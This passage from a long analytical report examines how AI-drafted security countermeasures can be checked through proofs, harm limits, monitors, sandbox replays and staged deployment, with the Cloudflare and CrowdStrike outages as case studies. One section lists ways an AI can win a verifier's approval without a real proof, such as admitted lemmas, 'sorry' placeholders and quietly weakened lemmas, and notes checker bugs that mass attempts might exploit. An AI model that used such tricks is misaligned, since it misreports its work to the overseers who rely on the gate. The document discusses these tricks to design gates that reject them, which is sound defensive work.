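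The model took an average of 5.4 minutes per lemma, not counting the time Coq took to check the results, but the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. Such delays matter for a defender because a countermeasure's proof is unfinished until every lemma is proved.

Experts had also done much of the experiment's work already by choosing the definitions, stating each lemma and ordering the lemmas so that each could build on earlier ones. Iris has been public for years, so the model may have seen its proofs in training, although Kan and colleagues found that the new proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. In a further test, the system took under two hours to prove 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof language, but versions of the same material already existed in Coq.

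The system also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, such as the locks that stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. Those proofs apply to versions of the library that researchers rewrote in a small model language, so they are valuable evidence about the design but do not directly cover the code that Rust programmers run.

*Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) deals more directly with working code, including C programs from operating systems and parsers. A conventional tool first breaks the question of whether a program meets its specification into separate conditions, which an AI system called Lemmanet then tries to prove. Lemmanet took 165 seconds per condition on average and cost between about $0.50 and $1.20, depending on the collection of programs. At that pace, attempting 100 conditions one after another would take more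 than four and a half hours. A defender could attempt them in parallel, but would still have to wait for the slowest to finish.

Drafting a countermeasure with a proof means writing code and proof together, and AI still often fails at this. Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026), in *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*, tested AI on 46 hard programming tasks in Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. A simple procedure, with one chance to repair a failed attempt, solved 15% of them. After OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had spent up to 24 hours improving the procedure on other tasks, the improved version solved 59%. The remaining failures would be visible because the verifier rejects them.

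Projects that start without a finished set of statements take longer. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to formalise and verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to shared data. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

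None of these projects timed the whole job an attack would require, which is to start from an unfamiliar failure, write a new countermeasure, state exactly what it must do and prove that it does so. It now seems plausible to write a small filter and prove it correct in minutes if the defender wrote the policy it is checked against months earlier. A patch to PHP is much harder to prove correct because PHP has no complete formal specification.

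Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for using AI to prove critical software correct before anyone attacks it. Galois is a verification company and has an interest in that conclusion, but the timings support it, because twenty-seven days is quite short for a planned project but far too long during an intrusion.

### What a valid proof can miss

A proof describes a model of the system, and the real system may do things the model leaves out. Necula and Lee deliberately ignored the processor's cache and timing because these did not matter for their filters. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit those details. A processor may run ahead on a guess and read memory that a bounds check should have protected. It then discards the result, but the read leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can detect by timing. In one demonstration, Google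 researchers used an eBPF program to read the kernel's memory this way. The Linux verifier had accepted the program, which never accessed memory out of bounds if judged by its instructions alone.

Testing the finished program helps find errors that a proof about the original would not reveal. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes an interpreter that an AI system built with the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) and then converted to C++. The conversion and the C++ compiler could each have introduced such errors. In testing, the C++ version ran on 98.2 million generated inputs over 12 hours without crashing or hanging.

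The trusted checker can also be wrong, even when it is small. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who built a verified checker for Coq's logic, reported in 2020 that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Most such bugs are hard to trigger by accident, but an AI that generates thousands of attempts until one passes may trigger one when a real proof is difficult to find. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written program reduces this risk and adds little time.

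There are simpler ways to get approval without a proof. Coq lets an author mark a lemma as admitted, so the program accepts it for now, and Lean has a similar placeholder called "sorry". An author can also assume the desired conclusion or quietly replace the lemma with an easier one. Kan and colleagues wrote rules to reject all of these tricks. A defender's gate would need the same rules, and the AI must not be able to edit them.

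A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog article, points out that the checker guarantees only the statement written in Lean. A person has to decide whether that statement matches the claim in ordinary language, and a mistake there produces no error message. Even specialists with years to work on it can fail to choose the right property to prove.

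In 2005, for example, researchers proved that the handshake in WPA2, the standard that came to protect most Wi-Fi networks, keeps the encryption key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven found that an attacker could replay one of the handshake's messages and make a device install a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The key stayed secret, as the proof had guaranteed, but the researchers in 2005 had not required each device to install a key only once.

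## Specifying a safe response to an unforeseen threat

Defenders are worse off than the researchers who verified WPA2, because they can't state exactly what it means to stop an attack they haven't seen. But they know their own system, so they can set limits on the response in advance. The online shop's operators could not have described PHP2Shell in September, but they could have written down that no emergency filter may alter an order, read the customer database or stay in force for more than two days.

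It therefore helps to split the specification into an effectiveness claim (that the countermeasure stops the attack) and a harm limit (what the countermeasure may do to everything else). *PatchBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that repair security flaws, checks the two separately.

Mistakes in the two parts have different consequences. If a filter fails to stop the attack, the defender can go back to the holding action, provided someone notices. Huang and Lie (2017) warn in *Sound Patch Generation for Vulnerabilities* that people who wrongly believe a flaw is fixed may remove firewall rules and other protections that were still working. If the harm limit is wrong, the countermeasure can cause damage even when it stops the attack.

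### Five limits to write in advance

Defenders can write at least five kinds of harm limit before they know anything about the attack:

- No new behaviour: for any input, the system does what it did before or returns an error.
- Preserved behaviour: requests that the defenders know to be legitimate get the same response as before.
- Bounded scope: the countermeasure touches only certain named parts of the system.
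- Reversibility: operators can withdraw the countermeasure and restore the earlier state.
- Expiry: the countermeasure stops at a set time unless someone renews it.

A ban on new behaviour rules out some good repairs. *PatchBench* describes a developer's patch that corrected how a program processed its input, allowing it to handle valid inputs it had previously mishandled. In an emergency, the developer would have to reject those inputs temporarily and make the full repair later.

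DARPA's *Assured Micropatching*, a research programme for old software whose source code may be missing, takes bounded scope to an extreme. It aims for patches that change the fewest possible bytes, partly because this should make it easier to prove that the rest of the program still works. But changing even one byte can have large effects, such as reversing a test so that the program admits everyone it used to refuse.

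If a filter expires while the attack continues, attackers can exploit the flaw again, so it is safer for the system to return to the holding action than to normal service.

### What a monitor can enforce

The gate can check some limits before a countermeasure takes effect, and a monitor can enforce others while it runs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a step that would break the policy. Firewalls and most of an operating system's protections work this way.

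Such a monitor observes only what the program has done so far, not what it will do later or would have done with a different input. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some identifiable bad event never happens. "Send no messages after reading a file" is an example. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block any attempt to send a message.

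In another of his examples, a monitor can enforce the rule that after a customer pays, the seller does nothing except deliver. It cannot guarantee delivery, because a seller who stops has not broken the rule. Missing a deadline, such as making a customer wait longer than ten seconds, is an identifiable bad event, but a monitor cannot prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

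A monitor that can only stop a countermeasure cannot make it keep serving customers, because a system that does nothing satisfies every policy such a monitor can enforce. Later researchers showed that monitors able to insert or suppress individual actions can enforce some further policies.

Schneider's account gives roughly these answers for the five limits:

| Limit | Can a monitor enforce it while the countermeasure runs? |
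|---|---|
| No new behaviour | Yes for a filter that can only pass or refuse requests; difficult for a patch, because the monitor would need to know what the original program would have done |
| Preserved behaviour | No; stopping the program also denies customers the old response |
| Bounded scope | Yes, by blocking access to anything outside the named parts |
| Reversibility | Only through a stricter rule, such as a ban on deleting data |
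| Expiry | Yes, by refusing to run the countermeasure after the deadline |

Defenders can write these limits separately and run a monitor for each, since the monitors together enforce all the policies. They also have to define each forbidden action completely. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule about files fails if its definition of sending omits one. A rule against reading the customer database would similarly have to cover backups and logs.

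### The shop's filter in symbols

Let s(x) be the response of the shop's software to a request x, and let A be the set of requests that the filter accepts. With the filter in place, the response is

f(x) = s(x) if x is in A, and f(x) = error otherwise.

For every request and any choice of A, f(x) is either the old response or an error, so the filter adds no new behaviour. The defender can check the filtering mechanism once, before any attack, and then let an AI choose A without proving this limit again.

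The formula treats each request separately, but a shop's software keeps a record of earlier requests. If the filter blocks a customer's cancellation and then accepts the warehouse's instruction to dispatch, the shop sends an order that the customer tried to cancel, exactly as it would have if the customer had never asked.

Now let T be the set of requests that trigger the flaw. The filter is effective if it accepts none of them:

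A ∩ T = ∅.

The defender usually knows only a few members of T, but a filter that accepts nothing (A = ∅) is certain to block all of T. This filter also adds no new behaviour, so it meets both conditions, and the gate approves it even though it takes the shop offline.

To rule this out, the defender can cap the share of legitimate traffic that the filter rejects. Let L be a recording of legitimate requests. The cap is

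(requests in L that the filter rejects) ÷ (all requests in L) ≤ c.

Suppose the shop recorded a million legitimate requests over 30 days and sets c at 0.1%. A filter may then reject at most 1,000 of them, so the filter that rejects everything fails.

Suppose the attack uses an unusually long text field, and the AI drafts a filter that rejects any field over 4,000 characters. No request in the recording has a field that long, so the measured rejection rate is zero. But about once every two years, a manufacturer sends the shop a recall notice for a dangerous product, with all the affected serial numbers in one long field. A 30-day recording has only about a 4% chance of containing such a notice. The filter therefore passes every check but blocks the next recall notice, and the shop keeps selling the dangerous product.

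A longer recording would not solve this, because the cap counts every request equally, even one about a fire hazard. If the recording contained one recall notice among a million requests, blocking that notice would use up only a thousandth of the allowance. If the filter rejects none of a million requests, and future traffic resembles the recording, the defender can be 95% confident that it will reject fewer than about three in a million, but this bound does not distinguish recall notices from other requests.

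The defender can add a list of requests that must always get through, but whoever writes it has to remember to include recall notices. Taking the shop offline would also have blocked the recall notice, but the manufacturer would probably have realised the shop was offline and telephoned. With the filter, the shop appears to be working normally, so the manufacturer is less likely to telephone.

A monitor could enforce a different cap while the filter runs, for instance by switching the filter off if it rejects more than 50 of the last 1,000 requests. But the monitor cannot distinguish rejected customers from rejected attacks, so a burst of attacks could cause it to switch the filter off.

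Premise 3 therefore holds for harms that defenders can list and for frequent legitimate uses that appear in a recording. It is weakest for rare but important uses that nobody thought to write down.

### Tools with limits built in

Some researchers have built tools that write countermeasures and limit the harm those countermeasures can do. One such tool, Talos (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017), adds a switch at the start of a function, a named block of the program. When an operator turns the switch on, the function skips its normal work and returns an error code that the rest of the program should already be able to handle.

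Talos finds suitable error codes by analysing the source code. For example, it looks for places where a function logs an error and then returns a fixed value. The defender needs to know which function contains the flaw, but does not need an explanation of the flaw or an example of the attack.

In one case, attackers had planted a backdoor in the function that answers the HELP command in ProFTPD, a file server. With the workaround on, the server answered all HELP commands with "Unknown command" but still transferred files normally.

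Huang and colleagues tried Talos on eleven real flaws in five programs, and it blocked the exploit every time. In three of the eleven cases, the flaw was in such a central function that disabling it badly reduced the program's availability. They also tested 320 workarounds one at a time, and 71.3% left the program's main functions working. Talos could protect 75.1% of all functions, so the share of potential flaws with an unobtrusive workaround is about

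0.751 × 0.713 = 53.5%.

This assumes that flaws are equally likely in every function. By comparison, the researchers found that ordinary configuration settings could avoid 25.2% of 182 published flaws. That sample included Internet Explorer and Microsoft Office, which have more useful settings. For the four server programs in the sample, the figure works out at about 14%, which makes the comparison more favourable to Talos.

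Talos sometimes used the wrong error code. In SQLite, a database program, this made a function return an empty result that the calling code could not handle, and the program crashed, but the attack still failed. Huang and colleagues had decided in advance to accept some crashes to keep data secret and intact, so their limit, like Schneider's monitors, does not guarantee that a program stays available. Operators can easily turn the workarounds on and off in a configuration file. Adding the switches to every suitable function slowed the programs by 1.3% on average.

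Senx, a later tool presented by Huang, Lie and colleagues in *Using Safety Properties to Generate Vulnerability Patches*, writes narrower patches. It uses rules that people write once for each kind of flaw, such as "never write past the end of a buffer". Senx runs the program on an input that triggers the flaw and identifies which rule the program broke. It then expresses that rule in the program's own variables and usually inserts a check that returns an error when the program would break the rule.

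They illustrate the advantage with a program that reverses a piece of text. The user supplies the text and a number n, and the program reserves room for n characters. It overflows when the text is longer than n. Suppose the available tests are these:

| n | Text | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | AB | BA |
| 1 | ABC | Error |
| 2 | ABC | Error |

A repair tool that relies on the tests might produce a patch that accepts only text shorter than three characters. That patch would pass all four tests but reject the text of a user who reserves room for ten characters and types five. Senx compares the length of the text with the reserved space, so its patch accepts that text. Like the recall notice, the five-character text is a legitimate input that was missing from the examples.

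Senx produced correct patches for 32 of 42 real flaws in eleven programs. It produced none for the other ten, most often because it could find no place in the program where all the variables in the check were available. Withholding a patch in such cases is deliberate, and Huang and Lie describe the guarantee as a patch that works under all conditions or no patch at all.

Senx also shows that people can sometimes write the effectiveness claim in advance. The rule about buffers applies to any program, even to flaws that nobody has found yet. But Senx had rules for only three kinds of flaw, so a new kind would have no rule. Its developers estimated that those three kinds made up about 25% of the flaws published in 2018.

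### Comparing a patch with the original program

When an AI can write any patch, the gate can use the original program as part of the specification. *DeepDiff* (2026) describes a program that crashes on a malformed name. A faulty patch prevents the crash by rejecting every name, including valid ones, so the program never creates the files its users ask for. The patch is still plausible because the developers' tests may not cover the change.

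*DeepDiff* proposes that a patch must change the program's behaviour on the input that triggers the flaw and preserve it on inputs that the vulnerable program already handled correctly. Running the old and patched programs on one valid name exposes the faulty patch. The defender does not need to know the correct output beforehand, because the old program produces it.

*PatchBench* instead compares AI-written patches with the developer's finished patch. This is a better standard for research because the old program's answers may be wrong, but during an attack there is no finished patch to compare with.

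Both approaches depend on which inputs the defender tries. Some tools avoid this by treating the input as an unknown and calculating which inputs make the two versions behave differently. The calculation grows quickly with the size of the program, so it is more practical for a small patch. This method can show that a patch changed nothing it shouldn't have, but the defender needs separate evidence that the patch stops the attack.

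### Limits on effects in the world

Comparing program outputs is of little use for a drug, whose harm limit has to refer to what happens in patients. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, outline a more general kind of gate with three parts:

1. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's output would affect its surroundings.
2. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
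3. The verifier produces a proof that the output meets the specification according to the model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

The proposal covers AI systems in general, not just emergency defences, and is a research programme rather than a working system. One of its examples is a check on the synthesis of DNA and other biological molecules. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would have to show that the risk of harmful use was below a chosen bound before anyone made the molecule.

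Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that living things and societies are too complex to model accurately enough, and they give several answers. A model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when knowledge is poor. For human behaviour, it can include a set of things people might do, and the specification must then hold for each of them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate enough models must be possible. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

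They illustrate the first answer with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, the guarantee is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. This is a good argument for making countermeasures expire, because a shorter run has fewer steps at which the model could be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

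The difficulty is knowing ε. Engineers can estimate it for a circuit breaker from long experience, but nobody has comparable records for the human immune response to a new vaccine. A model that accurately represented this uncertainty would leave the verifier unable to approve the vaccine. If the model understated the uncertainty, for example by treating antibodies as always protective, the verifier might have approved the respiratory vaccine of the 1960s that made children sicker.

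Every approach relies on assumptions, but some rely on far fewer than others. Applying the RECOVERY trial's results meant assuming that later patients would resemble earlier ones, but it did not require a model of how dexamethasone acts on the body. The argument from dangerous AI is also weaker for defenders than it looks, because a defender's model has to cover every serious side effect, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

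The proposal is more promising for systems that engineers designed and can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that one system may need rigorous models of its equipment and weaker ones of the people around it. They also recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready, much as the Simplex design does.

### When AI writes the specification

A defender in a hurry might ask an AI to write the specification as well as the countermeasure. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions give different results. The danger is that a specification may look reasonable but exclude almost nothing.

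Specifications for programs often take the form

{P} C {Q},

which means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. *VerusEval* (2026) explains two ways to satisfy this trivially. If P can never be true, the specification makes no demand on the code. An example would be a request that is both shorter than ten characters and longer than twenty. If Q is always true, such as "the filter accepts the request or rejects it", any code passes. A verifier will correctly report success in both cases.

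*LASA* (2025), a paper on computer chip security, gives a subtler example. The rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a system in which nobody ever sends a request. An automatic test can detect this by replacing "grant" first with something that is always true, then with something that is always false. If the system passes both times, the result didn't depend on grants.

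Other mistakes take closer reading to find. In one *VerusEval* case, an AI-written specification required the returned list to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the given collection, so a program could have passed by returning any list of that length.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) measured such errors on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Its tests included inputs that contestants had used to break one another's solutions, and these were essential for finding specifications that allowed wrong answers. Asking GPT-5.3-Codex to review its own specifications was useful, but it approved 49 of the 191 (26%) that the tests had shown to be wrong. Contest problems also come with precise descriptions, which a company under attack will rarely have.

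Showing the AI a faulty program can make its specification worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that AI wrote a well-formed specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of incorrect programs. Many of the specifications still rejected the faulty program, but some accepted it, more often because the program's mistake had misled the AI than because the AI had written too weak a rule. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 against 12 in one group of programs and 21 against 13 in another. An AI that reads its own patch while writing the specification could make the same error, describing what the patch does instead of what it should do.

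Many researchers have judged AI-written specifications by whether a given program satisfies them, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes. An empty specification scores very well on that measure. *Spec-Harness* (2026) instead measures how much of a program's behaviour a specification captures, and reports to the AI which clause is too weak or too strong.

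In EviRepair, the multi-agent repair system, AI writes both the list of inputs to block and the list of behaviours to preserve. A patch must satisfy both lists, but because the system wrote them itself, Shi and colleagues also require a reviewing agent to conclude that the patch fixes the root cause. That reviewer is also an AI, so it may share the blind spots of the agents that wrote the lists.

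Before an attack, defenders have time to test their harm limits by submitting countermeasures that ought to fail. The shop's operators could submit a filter that blocks everything, one that blocks refunds and one that never expires. If the gate approves any of them, the operators can correct the limit and try again. An AI could suggest hundreds of bad filters, and a mistake at that stage would waste only some of the operators' time. During the attack, the AI would draft the filter and the effectiveness claim but would have no permission to edit the limits.

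## Sandbox trials and staged deployment

In a trial, defenders run the countermeasure and watch what happens, so they can find harms that nobody thought to put in the specification. The shop's operators might not specify that product pages must load within two seconds, but they would notice if a new filter made them take twenty. How well a trial supports premise 4, that the gate catches bad drafts, depends on what the trial exposes the draft to and how long it runs.

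| Trial | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the attack in a sandbox | The countermeasure does not stop this attack | Other routes to the same flaw; harm to legitimate users |
| Replaying recorded legitimate traffic | Rejected requests, changed answers and slow responses in common uses | Uses that are not in the recording; failure to stop the attack |
| Simulation | Bad behaviour in conditions too rare or dangerous to create on purpose | Anything the simulation leaves out or gets wrong |
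| Staged deployment on live systems | Problems with real equipment, data, users and load | Delayed harm, harm to rare users, and attacks that come after the trial |

### Trials away from the live system

If an attack fails against a patched copy of a program, the patch may have stopped it, or the copy may not be running. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that writes its own exploits and tests patches against them. The system therefore labels each replay as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout or a patched program that does not compile counts as inconclusive, whereas a check that recorded only whether the attack had succeeded would approve the patch in either case.

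*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds another step. The attack must work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again after the tester removes the patch. The last replay helps rule out coincidences, such as a test server that stopped at the wrong moment. It is also a small test of whether defenders can withdraw the patch. AI-written patches for 23 flaws all passed, but only 11 of the flaws were in an independent project. The researchers also relied on the AI worker's own transcript of the test output instead of rerunning the tests. A defender's gate should run the replay itself rather than rely on such a transcript.

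Wang and colleagues call such checks "complete but not sound" because every correct patch passes, but some plausible, incorrect patches also pass. Vigilante, a system for stopping worms, used a sandbox replay only to confirm that an attack was real.

The defender can replay legitimate traffic to check for the opposite mistake, a countermeasure that blocks ordinary users. The defender sends the same recorded requests to two copies of the system, one with the countermeasure and one without, and compares the responses. Each copy needs its own database and a dummy payment service, or the shop would charge its customers a second time. Requests that fail only because a recorded login has expired will fail on both copies, so the defender can ignore them. At 1,000 requests a second, the shop could replay its 30-day recording of a million requests in about 17 minutes.

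A test environment always differs from the real one. In the Netflix paper *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) call maintaining a complete copy of a live system challenging and perhaps impossible. Some slowdowns appear only under real load.

In February 2026, Cloudflare's tests missed a mistake in a new cleanup task. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task was supposed to fetch a list of internet address blocks awaiting deletion. The task sent the "pending deletion" option without a value, so the server returned every block that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the task started deleting them all. Cloudflare's test environment closely resembled the live one, but its sample data was not good enough to expose the mistake. Engineers had successfully tested the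 steps a customer would take, but not the task making changes on its own.

### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose a countermeasure fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean trial 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If nothing goes wrong in n uses, the defender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule works well for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no complications.

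To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, a defender needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. A web service that handles 1,000 requests a second reaches that number in 30 seconds. A medical device that a hospital uses 50 times a day would take 600 days, although 600 identical devices could reach it in one day.

A canary, the small share of systems that receives a change first, collects evidence more slowly than the whole service. If it handles 1% of those 1,000 requests a second, it needs 50 minutes to reach 30,000. In ten minutes it handles 6,000, enough to rule out only failure rates above about one in 2,000.

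The rule also assumes that later uses will resemble those in the trial. Thirty thousand requests from half a minute at three in the morning are poor evidence of how the defence will perform during the Friday sale.

### Reading a canary

Crashes are easy to count, but a filter that slows some pages is harder to judge because pages are sometimes slow anyway. Netflix therefore runs canary tests as experiments. It randomly assigns some users or traffic to the new version and an equivalent group to the old one, then compares the two groups.

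Engineers have to decide when to look at the results. If they look too early, they may miss a small problem, and if they wait, a large problem harms more users. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers often dealt with this by repeating an ordinary statistical test as data came in. Each repetition raises the chance of a false alarm, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 19% when applied ten times to accumulating data. During an attack, a false alarm could lead the defender to withdraw a countermeasure that works.

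They recommend sequential tests, which keep the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the results are checked. Engineers can therefore check after every request and stop as soon as there is enough evidence of harm. The trial also ends once any remaining difference is too small to matter. This rule caps the number of observations, so a defender who knows the traffic rate can calculate the longest possible verification latency.

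Netflix's tests compare whole distributions because an average can hide serious harm. One of its measures is the delay between pressing play and seeing the video start. A change could leave the average delay the same while people with slow connections wait much longer. To check for this, let F_old(x) be the share of users who wait no longer than x with the old version, and F_new(x) the same share with the new one. The new version is no slower if

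F_new(x) ≥ F_old(x) for every x.

The defender has to estimate both curves from data. For a single look at n observations in each group, one of the formulas Lindon and colleagues use gives a margin of error on the difference of

2 × √(ln(4/0.05) / 2n)

at 95% confidence. With 30,000 observations in each group, the margin is 1.7 percentage points. The same 30,000 uses could rule out a crash rate of 0.01%, but a slowdown that affects 1% of users might go unnoticed. A sequential test needs a wider margin still, as the price of allowing repeated looks.

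### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, which affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes, began with a change that skipped staged deployment. Engineers were raising the web filter's size limit a few machines at a time. Their rule-testing tool did not itself affect customer traffic, and they switched it off everywhere at once.

Cloudflare organises its filters as sets of rules. Most rules block, log or skip a request, but an "execute" rule runs another set of rules inside the first. The testing tool was one of these inner sets. The engineers turned it off with a killswitch, an emergency control for disabling a misbehaving rule. The software correctly skipped the inner set, but then failed when recording the missing results.

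The bug affected only customers who used both Cloudflare's older software and its standard set of filter rules. A canary that included some of these customers would probably have exposed the bug within seconds.

Cloudflare had a similar outage on 18 November, lasting about two hours and ten minutes, after a faulty data file for its bot detector went to the whole network. The company then began work on staging such changes but had not finished by 5 December. It already released new versions of its software gradually, but both outages began with changes it treated as settings or data.

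### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, made the same distinction with worse results. Its Falcon sensor runs inside the Windows kernel and starts early when the computer boots, to catch malicious software that also starts early. New sensor software went first to CrowdStrike's own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

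The company also sent out "Rapid Response Content", small files that specify which behaviour the sensor should look for. These reached customers' computers without staged deployment. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that they were meant to respond to new threats "at operational speed".

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could recognise attacks on the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. A definition file listed 21 pieces of information for the new detection rules to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch went unnoticed because every test, including 12 automated cases, used a wildcard for the 21st item. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing item.

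The new type of rule passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released the first rule that day. It released three more in April. All four used the wildcard and worked normally.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st item. Both had passed an automatic validator, which assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items, as the definition file stated. The company also relied on the March stress test and the earlier successes. When a sensor next had to apply the rule that checked the 21st item, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

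By then, the earlier rules had run for months on a very large number of computers. The 3/n rule would have given an extremely low failure rate, but none of those uses involved a specific value in the 21st item, so none counted as a relevant clean use for the new rule.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of sensors were back online on 24 July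 and about 99% on 29 July.

The update was routine and meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike did not describe any attack in progress that would have made an hour's delay dangerous.

The company has since changed several parts of the process:

- The software that builds the sensor checks that the number of inputs matches the definition.
- The sensor checks that an item exists before reading it.
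- Automated tests use a specific value for every field, and engineers test each new rule, not just the first of its type.
- New rules go to a canary and then to successively larger groups of computers, with a waiting period after each step.
- Customers can choose where and when to install the rules.

The check for missing items would have prevented this crash, but staged deployment is more useful against future mistakes because it doesn't require anyone to know which field is wrong.

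### When staging costs too much

CrowdStrike's customers would have lost very little by waiting for a canary test, but a defender under attack may lose a great deal because most systems stay unprotected during the trial. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a countermeasure has a 5% chance of being bad. If the defender deploys it everywhere, a bad one costs 20 units a minute until they withdraw it after 25 minutes. The expected cost is

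0.05 × 20 × 25 = 25 units.

The defender could instead run a ten-minute canary on 1% of systems. Assume that it catches every bad change, and that the attack does a units of damage a minute when no system is protected. A good countermeasure protects the canary at once, but the other 99% of systems have to wait. The expected cost is then about

0.05 × (0.01 × 20) × 10 + 0.99 × a × 10 = 0.1 + 9.9a units.

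The two costs are equal when a is about 2.5. Below that, staging is better, and above it the defender should deploy everywhere at once. In this example, an attack has to do at least an eighth as much damage per minute as a bad change before it is worth skipping the canary. Changing one assumption at a time can move the threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Expected cost of deploying everywhere | Expected cost of staging, without the attack's damage | Attack damage per minute above which staging loses |
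|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| The canary catches only half of bad changes | 25 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| The canary needs only two minutes | 25 | 0.02 | 12.6 |
| 30% of changes are bad | 150 | 0.6 | 15.1 |
| Affected systems take 250 minutes to recover | 250 | 2.5 | 25 |

The last row resembles CrowdStrike's situation, since its customers' computers stayed broken long after it withdrew the update. If recovery is slow, staging is worthwhile even against a fairly damaging attack. The second row shows how the original assumption could fail, because a ten-minute canary on 1% of systems catches a crash that happens on every request but may well miss a failure that occurs once in 5,000 requests.

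The example also assumes that the attack does damage at a constant rate. That would be the wrong model for the Slammer worm, which would have done nearly all its spreading during a ten-minute canary.

A holding action can make staging worthwhile. If the shop goes offline, the attacker does no further damage through the website, but the shop might lose one unit a minute in sales. The operators could then readmit 1% of customers, watch for ten minutes and reopen fully. They would lose about 10 units this way, compared with 25 if they reopened to everyone with an untested filter.

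Software companies have more elaborate methods for choosing the size of each stage. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) sets a limit on the probability of losing too many orders:

Pr(Nδ ≤ −C | D) ≤ R.

N is the number of users who have the new feature, δ is its average effect on whether a user places an order, D is the data so far, C is the loss to avoid and R is the acceptable risk. If C is 100 orders and R is 5%, the next stage can grow only while the chance of losing 100 or more orders is at most 5%. The method gives the feature to no more than half of all users until a separate final decision. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) similarly sets a budget for the harm a release may do and chooses the stages so that the harm will probably stay within it.

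Both methods deal with ordinary product releases, where a delay means users get a feature later. A defender would also have to count the damage done to systems still waiting for protection. That would favour larger early stages, and sometimes deploying everywhere at once.

### What Cloudflare built afterwards

In December 2025, Cloudflare made staged changes its highest engineering priority. It already released new software gradually, first to its own employees' traffic, then to customers on free plans, and then to other customers. Each team had to define in advance which measurements would count as success or failure, how the release would proceed and how to reverse it. If a measurement went outside its limits, the system reversed the release automatically.

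Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the company had extended this process to settings and data. A new system called Snapstone bundles these changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if the network becomes unhealthy. Teams can use it for a data file like the one that caused the November outage or a switch like the one that caused the December outage. Cloudflare had concluded that near-instant changes to the whole network were often useful but rarely necessary. The company says most of its internal configuration changes no longer take effect everywhere at once.

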